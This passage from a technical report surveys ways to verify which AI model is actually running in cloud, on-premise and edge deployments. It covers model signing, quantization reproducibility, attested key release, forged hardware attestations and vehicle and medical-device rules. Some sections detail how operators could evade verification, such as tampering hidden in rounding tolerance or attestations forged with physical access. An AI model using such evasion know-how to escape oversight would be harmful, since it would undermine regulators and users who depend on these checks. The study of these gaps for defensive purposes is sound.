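*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach that doesn't need protected hardware. A training platform watches each job and produces a signed "bill of materials" listing the hashes of the data, the settings and the finished model. Developers can't run their own code on the platform, so they can't easily falsify the record, but everyone has to trust whoever operates it. The researchers suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform. The prototype handles only fairly simple models for classification and prediction. Its record ends with training, so an inspector would still have to check the deployed model against the recorded hash.

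### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company could watch for changes between formal audits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI, which he heads, would do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026).

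With access similar to an engineer's, such evaluators could check model identity in ways that a visiting auditor can't. They could hash the weights when the company approves a release and again on the machines that serve it, read the routing rules, and see each update to the system prompt or filters. They could publish the hash or a commitment to it, which would give customers a reference value from someone other than the provider. They might also notice if the company was preparing one system for inspectors and another for everyone else.

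How much evaluators can verify depends on the access they get. An evaluator who sees only models awaiting release could assess their dangers without learning what customers receive months later. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also limit their access or end the arrangement, whereas a provider that refuses the Commission access risks a fine. The public would also have to trust the evaluators, particularly if the company paid them or could veto what they published.

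The next step after the pledges was also voluntary. On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An external auditor could do many of the same checks as an embedded evaluator if the company agreed to include the live service in the audit.

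## On-premise deployment: when the operator holds the machine

An organisation that runs a model on its own servers can open the machine, read the disk and watch the software start, which no cloud customer can do. Everyone else has to rely on that organisation. The evidence needed therefore depends on whether it must convince the organisation itself, a developer whose secret weights are on its servers, or an outsider such as a regulator or a patient.

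### Signed files for an organisation's own use

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model first needs to check that it has the files the developer released. It can hash the files and compare the result with a published hash, but it needs a hash it can trust. An attacker who had broken into the download site could alter the files and post a hash that matches them.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The developer signs a list of every file in the model and its hash. The list includes the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If an attacker replaces a file, or combines the weights of one version with the settings of another, the signature becomes invalid. The signature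 is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

The developer still has to protect the signing key. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids the need to keep one for long, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains:

1. The developer's training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
2. It signs the model, and the signature and certificate go into a transparency log.
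3. The developer publishes the certificate with the model, along with proof that the log contains the entry. Anyone can then check the signature later, even though the certificate has expired.

The log also helps a company notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name.

Users have to specify whose signature they expect, because an attacker can produce a valid signature under another name. IBM's *Signature verification* page tells users of its open-weight Granite models to check for one particular IBM address. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then checks them with an open-source tool.

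### Quantized copies

Many organisations run a smaller, quantized copy of a model, often made by someone else, instead of the files that the developer signed. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but a dishonest person could sign an altered model just as easily.

Checking a quantized file means repeating the quantization from the signed weights and comparing hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) investigated how often this is possible. Of the 200 most-downloaded collections of model files in GGUF, a popular format for running models locally, they examined the 198 that contained weights. None recorded the full software environment used to quantize the model. GGUF has no field for this information, and only 19 of the 198 descriptions named the release of the quantization software.

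Two honest people can quantize the same weights in different environments and get different files, because the software searches for the best scale for each block of weights, and small rounding differences can change the result. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one step with one rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36. The product is 1.3653. If the computer rounds it to 1.37 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01, but if it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0053.

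The result of 0 out of 198 doesn't mean that anyone tampered with the files or that they are impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four of the collections. The published descriptions were not enough to reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the number format of each part, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one type of processor and five on another. They also needed the original calibration data, which the quantizer uses to decide which weights matter most, because recalculating it gave a different result.

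A checker that accepts small differences leaves room for tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, spread evenly, could pass as ordinary variation, and a targeted change could escape their statistical test. They found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested and made the model only slightly worse (perplexity rose by 0.06%), but it isn't the software's default.

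An organisation can avoid most of this trouble by quantizing the signed weights itself and recording the hash of the result. It then has to trust its own tools and staff, but not an anonymous uploader.

### From the disk to memory

A correct file on disk doesn't show which model is in memory. Suppose a hospital installs version 2 of a model, checks its signature and forgets to restart the serving program. Patients' questions still go to version 1, which is still in memory. A program might also check one file and then load another, because its settings point to the wrong folder or because somebody replaced the file in between.

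*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a system that closes the gap between checking and loading. It reads the files into memory once, checks them there, and passes the same bytes to the program that runs the model. If b stands for the bytes and h for the approved hash, the system requires

H(b) = h and bytes loaded = b.

A system that checks the files and then has the program reopen them by name meets only the first condition. The system also decrypts a private adapter in memory, so that a readable copy never reaches an ordinary file. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* applies the same principle inside a protected environment, where the system hashes the copy in protected memory instead of the one on disk.

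Checking a large model at every start takes time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), a paper from Intel Labs, estimates that a CPU needs several minutes to hash a 100 GB model. It proposes hashing the model on the GPU that will run it, which is faster and checks the weights where they are used. On current hardware, this method lacks hardware attestation and protection against tampering. Both depend on Intel's TDX Connect, which extends the protected environment to the GPU. Without it, an administrator who controlled the machine could presumably falsify the result.

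That may not matter much to an organisation checking its own work, but it matters much more when somebody else has to rely on the record. An organisation checking itself is mainly looking for mistakes, and a serving program that records the hash of whatever it loads would catch most of them.

### Releasing the key only to an attested machine

Some developers keep their weights secret but have customers, such as banks and hospitals, that won't send their data to an outside service. The developer could install the model on the customer's servers, but an administrator there could copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed for this mutual distrust, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds the concern that the developer's software might attack the servers it runs on.

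The usual solution is to deliver the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. NVIDIA publishes a reference design for this, which NVIDIA last updated on 1 June 2026. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the exchange:

1. The developer builds and signs an image of a confidential virtual machine containing the serving software. It encrypts the weights, writes a policy stating which machines may have the key, and puts the key and policy in a key manager on the customer's site.
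2. The customer's technicians set up the hardware, switch the GPU to confidential mode and start the developer's image.
3. The verifier sends a fresh nonce. Software inside the virtual machine returns signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and the measured software, all tied to that nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and the policy.
5. A key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
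6. The serving software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The customer's technicians can switch the machine off or refuse to start it, but they should never see the weights. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* adds that every component that can read the weights, prompts or answers must be inside the attested environment.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists tests for confirming that the arrangement refuses the key when it should:

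| Event | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Somebody starts an unapproved image | The machine gets no key |
| Somebody changes the firmware, disk image or number of virtual processors | The machine gets no key |
| The GPU is not in confidential mode | The launch, the attestation or the key release fails |
| The data needed to check the evidence is missing or out of date | Attestation fails before the key release |
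| The key manager is unavailable | The service doesn't run |
| The developer disables the key | The model fails to decrypt at start-up |

Commercial use seems to have begun. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page lists SpaceXAI and Deepgram. Dell supplies SpaceXAI's models for use on customers' own premises. Deepgram, a speech-recognition company, uses key-management software from the security company Fortanix.

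The scheme depends heavily on who controls the key manager and the reference values. The key manager is on the customer's site, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that the design offers no protection if an attacker takes over the key-release administrator's role. In a variant for software containers, also called NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the platform operator helps register the reference values. The developer should check those values independently, because the scheme is supposed to work without trust in the operator.

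### What the customer learns from the exchange

Most of the evidence in this exchange goes to the developer, who uses it to check whether the customer's machine is safe enough to receive the weights. The customer wants to know whether the encrypted files contain the model it paid for.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the design says that both parties can verify that the model runs in the approved environment. But the design lets the developer keep the weights outside the image, on a separate encrypted disk or in an online store, so the image's measurement may not identify them. The customer could detect a new version by hashing the encrypted files, but couldn't tell what had changed.

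NVIDIA also says that the protections don't cover a malicious image supplied by the developer, and suggests that customers with strict requirements ask for a source-code review or reproducible builds. Identifying the model would also require an attested hash of the decrypted weights and an auditor's statement of which model that hash belongs to.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, proposed a standard that would record both the model and the conditions for releasing its key. Its Weight Custody Manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software. OPAQUE executive Imran Siddique describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign the manifest.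 The manifest can also link to an OpenSSF signature, which connects the weights to their publisher.

The exchange resembles NVIDIA's. As in attested cloud services, the machine's evidence covers a temporary encryption key as well as the nonce and the software's measurement. If the evidence matches the manifest, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the temporary key can read it. An operator who forwarded evidence from somebody else's approved machine would therefore receive an encrypted key it couldn't read.

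The standard also requires the machine to renew its authorisation at set intervals after the first release. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving and erase the key. In NVIDIA's tests, by comparison, disabling a key takes effect when the machine starts, so a machine already running might continue for some time. Siddique cautions that changing a status in the software doesn't prove that the machine has erased the key from memory.

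The public demonstration doesn't test any of this on protected hardware. It runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The program released the key when Siddique gave it an approved measurement and refused when the measurement was changed, because the new one wasn't in the manifest. The 91 accompanying checks passed, but they also use synthetic certificates and don't cryptographically verify GPUs.

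These results show that the rules work as written in OPAQUE's own software. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The AMD and Intel servers were in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, so those runs provide little evidence about a machine in a customer's own building. Siddique describes the 91 checks as a self-test, not an independent certification.

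A manifest could help a regulator because it records which weights and software the parties approved. The broker's log could also show when each machine received the key. But a hospital with the key to an approved model might still send patients' questions to a cheaper one, so the regulator also needs evidence of which model produced the answers.

### When the operator is the suspect

A regulator or patient has neither the organisation's access to the machine nor the developer's control over the key. Hardware attestation appears to offer what they need. Imamura, for example, describes open-source serving software that includes a hash of the model's secret weights in the attestation. An outsider can confirm from the source code that the software calculates the hash correctly, so they don't have to trust the operator.

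This reasoning assumes that the operator can't access the chip's signing key. In 2025, researchers showed that physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment were enough to forge attestations on current server chips, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Its author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain network that depends on such chips, and acknowledges that the problem affects Ritual too.

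Intel and AMD responded that their products don't promise to prevent attacks requiring physical access. NVIDIA likewise says its on-premise design doesn't cover physical attacks. This position is reasonable for these products' main market, the large cloud companies. They have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, and an attacker would probably need help from several employees. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple, as saying that removing the host from the trust boundary is a bad goal because no security layer has ever been bulletproof. She thinks the technology's real value is in making customers' data too expensive to obtain, and she argues that a cloud company would risk its whole business by ordering staff to steal it.

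Critics reply that this argument assumes the operator and the attacker are different people. A hospital suspected of running an unapproved model owns the server and employs the guards, so it can take as long as it likes to attack it and needs no outside accomplice. One of the research teams drew a similar conclusion about blockchain networks and recommended that the networks stop admitting arbitrary machine owners as trusted members. Firmware updates can't fix the weakness, so it will last as long as the affected hardware.

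The critics are right that an outsider can't treat an attestation as proof against an operator who is willing to attack the chip. But attestation does stop an administrator from hiding a substitution just by editing a configuration file. They would have to attack the hardware, which takes skill and would be hard to explain to a court as an accident. That might well deter a hospital trying to save money on computing. A regulator should be more cautious where the operator has a lot to gain, and shouldn't accept a signed report as conclusive when the chip makers themselves exclude the relevant attack from their threat model.

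### Can anyone vouch for the machine's surroundings?

Most proposed remedies add evidence about who has the machine and how well they protect it, which an ordinary attestation doesn't include. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that a computer in a basement, running the firmware Google publishes for its confidential virtual machines, could produce an Intel attestation report that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre.

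A hardware inventory, like the ledger Apple keeps of its servers at Google, would at least exclude unknown machines. Intel has published a more general method, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls the processor with a particular identifier. The processor's attestations include the same identifier, so a verifier can match the two. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, so the old endorsement no longer applies. This helps an honest operator recover from a stolen key. Intel hadn't released the tools when the post describing the method appeared.

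An inventory gives little protection against a dishonest hospital, because the hospital would sign a truthful endorsement stating that it controls its own server. The regulator would learn from it whom to hold responsible, but not whether the hospital had opened the machine.

Site inspections give more direct evidence. An inspector can compare serial numbers with the inventory, look for added equipment and check who has keys to the server room. But the owner controls the room between visits. Tamper-evident seals and cameras can provide evidence about that period if the inspector applies the seals and somebody other than the operator keeps the recordings. They reveal interference only when someone checks them, so a patient might receive months of answers from a compromised machine before the next visit. Seals also can't help if an attacker has already taken the signing key, unless the owner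 resets the processor before the inspector applies them and the verifier stops accepting the old identity.

Another proposal is to prove where the machine is. In a scheme called Proof of Cloud, independent witnesses confirm that a protected machine belongs to a particular cloud company, even if the company makes no statement itself. This helps because the company's guards keep the user away from the hardware. For an on-premise server, proof of location would only confirm that the machine was in the suspected organisation's own building.

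These remedies work best when somebody independent controls physical access. A regulator could require a high-risk system to run in a shared data centre where the hospital owns the server but can't enter the room without an escort. The hospital would then have to trust the data centre's staff not to interfere with the machine, and might reasonably refuse if it had moved the model on-premise to avoid relying on anyone else.

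A regulator can also collect evidence that doesn't depend on the hospital's chip. Running the same work on machines under different operators helps establish integrity, because one honest operator is enough to expose a discrepancy. The regulator could therefore keep the approved model on its own machine, replay a random sample of the hospital's requests and compare the answers, allowing for ordinary rounding differences. The hospital might supply false records, so the sample should include questions and answers that patients saved independently. A cryptographic proof would be valid whoever owned the server, but proofs are still too slow to generate for every answer.

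### Sites without a network connection

Some organisations keep their AI servers off the internet. This makes it harder for attackers to get in, but also cuts the verifier off from the information it uses to judge the evidence.

An organisation can check a model's signature offline if it already has the necessary certificates. A technician can bring in the model on a disk, along with Sigstore's proof that the signature is in its log. But the offline check won't show whether the developer has since withdrawn the model because of a serious fault.

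Attestation needs more outside information, namely current reference values and lists of withdrawn certificates. In *Reference Implementations*, NVIDIA instructs disconnected sites to store the GPU reference values in advance. In the Fortanix-based implementation it describes, the virtual machine normally contacts Fortanix's services over the network for attestation and keys. Fortanix also sells versions of these services that customers can run on their own premises.

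Stored revocation lists go out of date. Suppose a site brings in new lists on the first of each month, and a chip maker withdraws a certificate on 3 March. The site's verifier will keep accepting that certificate until 1 April, 29 days later. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because it doesn't update the verifier's stored lists.

The site can set an expiry date for the stored information, after which the verifier refuses to approve anything. NVIDIA's tests require this kind of refusal. But if lists brought in on 1 March are valid for 30 days, they expire on 31 March, a day before the next delivery. A server that restarts that day won't get its key, and a hospital department may be without its model until someone brings new lists. A longer expiry period avoids such failures but leaves more time to exploit a withdrawn certificate.

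The right period depends on what the model does. A hospital that could fall back on its usual procedures might accept a week's limit, but one that relied on the model in emergencies might prefer a longer limit, with a rule for exceptions. Someone also has to protect the verifier's clock, because an operator who could set it back a month could make expired lists look current. The renewal deadlines in the Weight Custody Manifest also depend on a reliable time source.

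Sharing stored attestation results creates a similar problem. NVIDIA's licence terms let companies that build products on its attestation service keep copies of the results, but require them to tell their users promptly if NVIDIA revokes any. A company can't easily notify users promptly at a site it can reach only by courier.

A regulator doesn't have to rely on the site's own verifier. An inspector could bring a laptop with current reference values and withdrawal lists, connect it to the server, send a new nonce and check the reply. That would avoid the problem of outdated lists for the day of the visit. The inspector could also examine the server for signs of interference, which nobody can do over a network.

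## Edge deployment: phones, vehicles, medical devices and sensors

An inspector can check a hospital's server in person, but nobody can visit every phone, car and heart monitor that runs an AI model, so these devices have to produce evidence about themselves. Many already contain hardware for this. Phones routinely send attestation reports to the servers behind banking apps and games, but these reports describe the device, the operating system and the app, not the AI model.

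### Roots of trust inside devices

Protected hardware in phones mainly looks after secrets. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives biometric authentication and the protection of cryptographic keys as its usual jobs. Devices use several designs:

- A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or equivalent firmware, found in most PCs and some industrial equipment. It holds the registers that measured boot extends, and signs their values.
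- The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) suits cheap devices that have no room for a separate security chip. It derives keys from a built-in secret and the hashes of the device's software.
- Arm TrustZone divides a processor into a "normal world" for the operating system and apps, and a "secure world" for a few small trusted programs. Many phones and microcontrollers have it.
- The Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a newer design that lets a device create confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms.
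- Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor within Apple's chips. It stores keys that an app can use but never read.

DICE builds the software's identity into the keys themselves. Let u be the built-in secret, f the first program that an update can change, and g the program that f starts. When the device starts, the hardware calculates

s₁ = H(u ‖ H(f)),

passes s₁ to f and hides u until the next restart. The program f then calculates s₂ = H(s₁ ‖ H(g)) and passes it to g. The device derives its signing keys from these secrets. If somebody alters f, both secrets change, so the altered software can't sign with the approved software's key. A designer could add a model's hash as one more link, and a new model would then produce a new key. The device would need a new certificate after every legitimate update.

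TrustZone is much more widespread than CCA but offers little memory for AI. *GuaranTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) reports that common secure-world software allows only 16 to 64 MB of memory, and that manufacturers restrict who may write programs for it. CCA's realms can use as much memory as the device has available.

Most work applying these technologies to AI has aimed at secrecy. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes the usual case as one in which a model's owner distrusts whoever runs the computer. It proposes using the hardware to tie licensed weights to one device so that a buyer couldn't copy them to another.

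### What a phone attests to

Android's Key Attestation began as a way to show that a phone's hardware protects a cryptographic key. An app's server sends a challenge, the app creates a key, and the phone signs a certificate describing the key and the phone's state. The certificates lead back to a root of trust held by Google, according to Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials*.

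The certificate fields listed in the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* include the operating system's version, its security patches, whether the phone is locked against unapproved systems, and the app that requested the key. The "attestationIdModel" field holds the phone's model, not an AI model. The newest versions add a hash of a list of software modules, but the list contains only the modules' names and version numbers.

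This evidence can still identify a model indirectly. During verified boot, an Android phone checks signatures on its firmware and entire operating system, and the certificate includes a hash from this check. If the manufacturer ships a model as part of the system software, a verifier who knows which model came with each release can identify it from that hash.

Play Integrity is a Google service that appraises such evidence for app developers. Google's *Integrity verdicts* explains the main results:

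- The app either matches a version that Google Play distributes or doesn't.
- The device earns a "basic", "device" or "strong" label. On recent versions of Android, the middle label requires a locked phone running a certified manufacturer's system, and the strong label also requires a security update within the last year.
- The user's account either has a licence for the app or doesn't.

The relying party then sets its own policy. In its guidelines, Germany's interior ministry (BMI) tells developers of digital identity wallets to require the strong label on phones with Android 13 or later, to check the app's name, version and signing certificate, and to reject evidence more than about five minutes old. A wallet provider that followed these rules would still have no information about any AI model on the phone.

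Apple's App Attest works similarly on Apple devices. Apple's *DCAppAttestService* describes how an app creates a key in the Secure Enclave and asks Apple to certify it. The app can then sign its requests with the key. In Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server issues a fresh challenge each time the app has to send attestation data. Apple promises developers that the request came from a genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device and that nobody altered it. At its 2026 developer conference, Apple extended the service to Macs running macOS 27, though some types of app extension still can't use it.

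| Service | Device | Operating system | App | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Attestation | Whether hardware protects the key, and optionally the serial number | Boot state, version and patches | The app that requested the key | No field |
| Play Integrity | Whether it is genuine and certified | Whether a certified system is running, and at the top level whether it is up to date | Whether it matches a version on Google Play | No field |
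| App Attest | Whether it is a genuine Apple device | Not among Apple's three promises | Whether it is a genuine copy | Not among Apple's three promises |

A developer could add the model to the evidence without waiting for Google or Apple, because both services let an app attach a hash of its own data. For a challenge n, weights w and answer y, the app could attach

H(n ‖ H(w) ‖ y)

and send H(w) and y alongside it. A server that recomputed this value would have evidence that a genuine app on a genuine device reported those weights with that answer. It would still depend on the app to hash the file it actually used.

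### Where the chain breaks

Many apps download their models separately, because a model can be much larger than the rest of the app and the developer may want to update it more often. If a translation app downloads a new model overnight, Play Integrity returns the same verdict as the day before, because the app, the operating system and the phone are unchanged.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) addresses this gap by requiring two kinds of evidence before a device receives keys or data. Attestation covers the software and hardware that will run the model, while provenance covers the model file, including who built it and on what system. Both are needed because an approved system could load a malicious model if only attestation were checked, and a genuine model could run on a compromised device if only provenance were. Microsoft also wants the machine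 that built the model to attest to its own state, because a signature identifies the publisher but may not show whether its build system was secure. The guidance recommends a design but gives no test results.

A personal adapter trained on one user's messages gives that user's phone a configuration that no other phone has, so nobody can publish its hash in advance. A verifier could check the base model against a public reference value and separately ask for evidence that approved software trained the adapter. This evidence would show where the adapter came from, but not how it changes the model's answers.

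Neural processing units (NPUs), the AI accelerators in many phones, usually belong to TrustZone's normal world. If a protected program passes its calculations to an NPU there, compromised system software might read the weights or change the results. Microsoft warns more generally that GPU and NPU drivers, and hardware with direct memory access, add to the components a verifier has to trust. Keeping the calculations on the main processor avoids these problems but can be very slow. On one test board, an 8-billion-parameter model took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt that way.

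### How reference values multiply

A manufacturer may also ship the same model in many different files. Suppose it supports three versions. It offers each in four number formats, so that older phones can use smaller files, and compiles each format for five families of chips. That makes

3 × 4 × 5 = 60

files, each with its own hash. All 60 reference values are valid, so a verifier that knew only one would reject honest phones running any of the other 59. Every new version adds 20 values. If the manufacturer retires the oldest version at the same time, the total stays at 60, but a third of the list has changed.

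The total grows much faster if the device combines the model and the operating system in a single measurement. With ten supported system releases, the verifier would need 60 × 10 = 600 reference values, compared with 60 + 10 = 70 if the device measured the two separately. However, separate checks could approve a model and a system release that nobody has tested together, unless the verifier has a rule against that combination.

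Operating systems already have a similar problem. GrapheneOS is a version of Android that people can install on Google's Pixel phones. Its *Attestation compatibility guide* gives app developers a separate key fingerprint for each phone model and tells them to set up a process for adding new ones. For AI models, the manufacturer could sign a list that labels each hash with its version, number format and chip family. Verifiers would then need only the manufacturer's public key and the latest list.

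The 60 files with approved hashes may not all behave alike, so testing one of them isn't enough. They cover 12 combinations of version and number format, each built for five chips. The five builds of a combination should differ mainly in how they carry out and round the calculations, so an auditor might test each combination fully and run a shorter comparison on every build. Skipping the comparison would be risky, since a change of serving software alone can lower a model's scores.

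### Running models inside Arm's protected areas

Protecting the model while it runs would close some of these gaps. GuaranTEE was an early attempt to do this with CCA, and its designers wanted model providers to have proof that their genuine models were running on customers' devices. The same group used a similar design in a larger study, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*. It works as follows:

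1. The device obtains an approved realm image, containing an operating system and the software needed to run a model.
2. The normal operating software creates the realm, and trusted firmware measures its contents.
3. The realm connects to the model's provider and sends an attestation report.
4. The provider checks the report and sends the model over the encrypted connection.
5. Apps on the device pass questions to the realm and receive its answers through a shared folder.

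The firmware measures the realm before the model is loaded, so the initial measurement doesn't identify the model. The same is true of a generic loader in a data centre. A regulator would need a later measurement that covers the weights, and CCA's attestation report can include measurements made while the realm is running.

No CCA hardware was available for either study, so both used Arm's official simulator. It counts a program's instructions accurately but can't predict how long they would take to run on a real chip. The simulator also lacked a component needed for attestation, so Siby and colleagues couldn't implement that part of GuaranTEE.

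GuaranTEE found that a 16 MB image-recognition model took about 63% more instructions to run in a realm than in an ordinary virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues later found an increase of only 21% for the same model. The two studies had similar counts for the realm, at 362 million and 352 million instructions, so most of the difference comes from their counts for the ordinary virtual machine. That count varied widely between runs in GuaranTEE, which makes the later figure more credible. Across eight models of 9 to 1,169 MB, including a small chatbot, Abdollahi and colleagues found increases of 17% to 22%.

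Two other projects used real devices. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran language models in TrustZone's secure world on an Orange Pi, a small computer with a Rockchip processor. The largest was an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B, which needs about 8 GB of memory. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little for other apps, so the system expands the protected memory when a request arrives and loads the encrypted weights for each step just before running it.

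TZ-LLM also lets the secure world temporarily use the NPU. The full driver, about 60,000 lines long, stays in the normal world and handles scheduling and power, while a driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world starts the protected calculations. The first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to arrive than in a similarly optimised system without protection, and generation was 1.3% to 4.9% slower. This shows that a useful language model can run inside TrustZone with the help of an accelerator. But Wang and colleagues designed TZ-LLM to prevent theft of the weights, not to prove to an outsider which weights were running.

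The most direct evidence about model identity comes from a much smaller device. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, used a microcontroller board with 256 KB of working memory, the sort of processor found in sensors. They assume that malware may control its ordinary software and try to send false results. VECODI creates a protected area within the normal world, where one program reads the sensor and runs the model without interruption. The secure world then signs a proof covering

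(program, counter, model ID, public input, output).

The counter prevents an attacker from replaying an old proof. Because the same program reads the sensor and runs the model, a verifier can be confident about where the input came from without seeing the input itself. This matters for a camera or heart monitor, whose data may be private.

The model was a 76 KB image classifier. Protection added 0.83 milliseconds to a calculation of about 1.16 seconds, or 0.07%. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds, which Kiri and colleagues leave out of the 0.07% because any system that signs its results would have that delay. Together, protection and signing add about 20% to the time taken by a sensor that signs nothing. The processor also ignores interrupts while the model runs, so a controller that had to react within a tenth of a second couldn't use this design on the same chip.

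In tests, the board blocked attempts to read the protected weights, replay a request, exceed the permitted number of uses and forge the link to the model. The tests covered each of these attacks once and excluded physical attacks. A valid proof identifies the model that the provider installed under a given ID, but the design assumes the provider is honest about which model that is.

| Source | Hardware | Models | Added cost | What the evidence shows about the model |
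|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siby and colleagues (GuaranTEE) | CCA simulator | One, 16 MB | 63% more instructions | Nothing yet, as attestation wasn't implemented |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | CCA simulator | Eight, 9 to 1,169 MB | 17% to 22% more instructions | The initial report covers the realm before the model arrives |
| Wang and colleagues (TZ-LLM) | Rockchip board | Several, up to about 8 GB | First token 5.2% to 28.3% later | The aim was secrecy |
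| Kiri and colleagues (VECODI) | Arm microcontroller | One, 76 KB | 0.07%, plus 230 ms to sign | The provider's model ID, with each result |

### Vehicles and medical devices

Regulators of cars and medical devices already need to know which software a product contains, and mostly rely on the manufacturer's records. UN Regulation No. 156 on vehicle software updates, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, introduced a software identification number called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation under which an authority approved that part of the vehicle. Software for automated lane keeping, which falls under Regulation 157, has an R157SWIN.

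An inspector can usually read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port. The manufacturer must protect the number against unauthorised changes and keep a register of the software versions that each number covers, with hashes or similar data for checking their integrity. If the manufacturer does not store the number in the car, it must declare the relevant software versions to the authority.

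The R157SWIN changes only when an update requires a new approval or an extension of the old one. A manufacturer could therefore retrain a lane-detection model and keep the same number if the change didn't affect the approval. The number is also a stored label, so reading it doesn't measure the running software. The register already contains suitable reference values, and many cars have security chips that could sign a measurement, but the regulation doesn't require the car to produce a signed measurement for a remote verifier.

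In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time, though a change outside the plan may need one.

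A plan might allow the maker of a heart monitor to retrain its model as long as the new version still detects at least 95% of the abnormal rhythms in a fixed test. One hospital could then have the third release and another the fifth, both lawfully. The FDA has in effect authorised a procedure for producing models as well as the original model. A verifier therefore needs evidence that the procedure produced the weights on the device and that they passed the test. Signed reports on fine-tuning and testing, like those PAL\*M produces in a data centre, could provide this evidence, but an FDA plan doesn't require them.

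Under American rules, medical devices also have a unique identifier, which stand-alone software displays at start-up or in a menu. Like the RXSWIN, it helps with recalls and honest mistakes, but software that an attacker has altered could still display the old identifier.

These arrangements impose legal duties on a known company, which is probably why regulators have managed without remote proof of which model is running. They work less well when an update fails on some devices or somebody modifies one after sale, because the manufacturer's records may then be wrong for the affected devices even if they are correct for the rest of the fleet.

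### Lost connections and old devices

Phones, cars and sensors may spend long periods offline, leaving them with outdated revocation lists, as happens with a disconnected server. Microsoft recommends that such devices run checks locally and postpone risky operations if they can't produce acceptable evidence. It also treats key release as a lease that expires unless the device supplies fresh evidence.

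Leases are better suited to chatbots than to cars. If the lease on a car's pedestrian-detection model expired in a tunnel, switching the model off could be more dangerous than continuing to run it unverified. A safer rule might let the car finish its journey and then disable automated driving until it reconnects. A sensor could use the VECODI approach, in which the device signs its results and a verifier checks them later, but the verifier would learn of a problem only after somebody had acted on the results.

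Old devices may fail a check even though nothing on them has changed. Suppose a manufacturer issues a phone's last security update on 1 March 2027. Under Google's rule for Android 13 and later, the phone loses its strong label a year later. The rule is sensible because an unpatched phone is easier to compromise, but the failure does not show whether the phone is still running the AI model the developer approved. Cars and hospital equipment often stay in use for well over a decade, so their manufacturers would have to maintain certificates, reference values and verification services long after they stop selling the product.

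### The owner's control and privacy

Attestation can penalise phone owners who replace the operating system. Play Integrity's middle label requires a certified manufacturer's system, so a phone running GrapheneOS can't get it, however secure GrapheneOS is. With Key Attestation, the app's developer has more control and can accept GrapheneOS by adding its fingerprints to the approved list.

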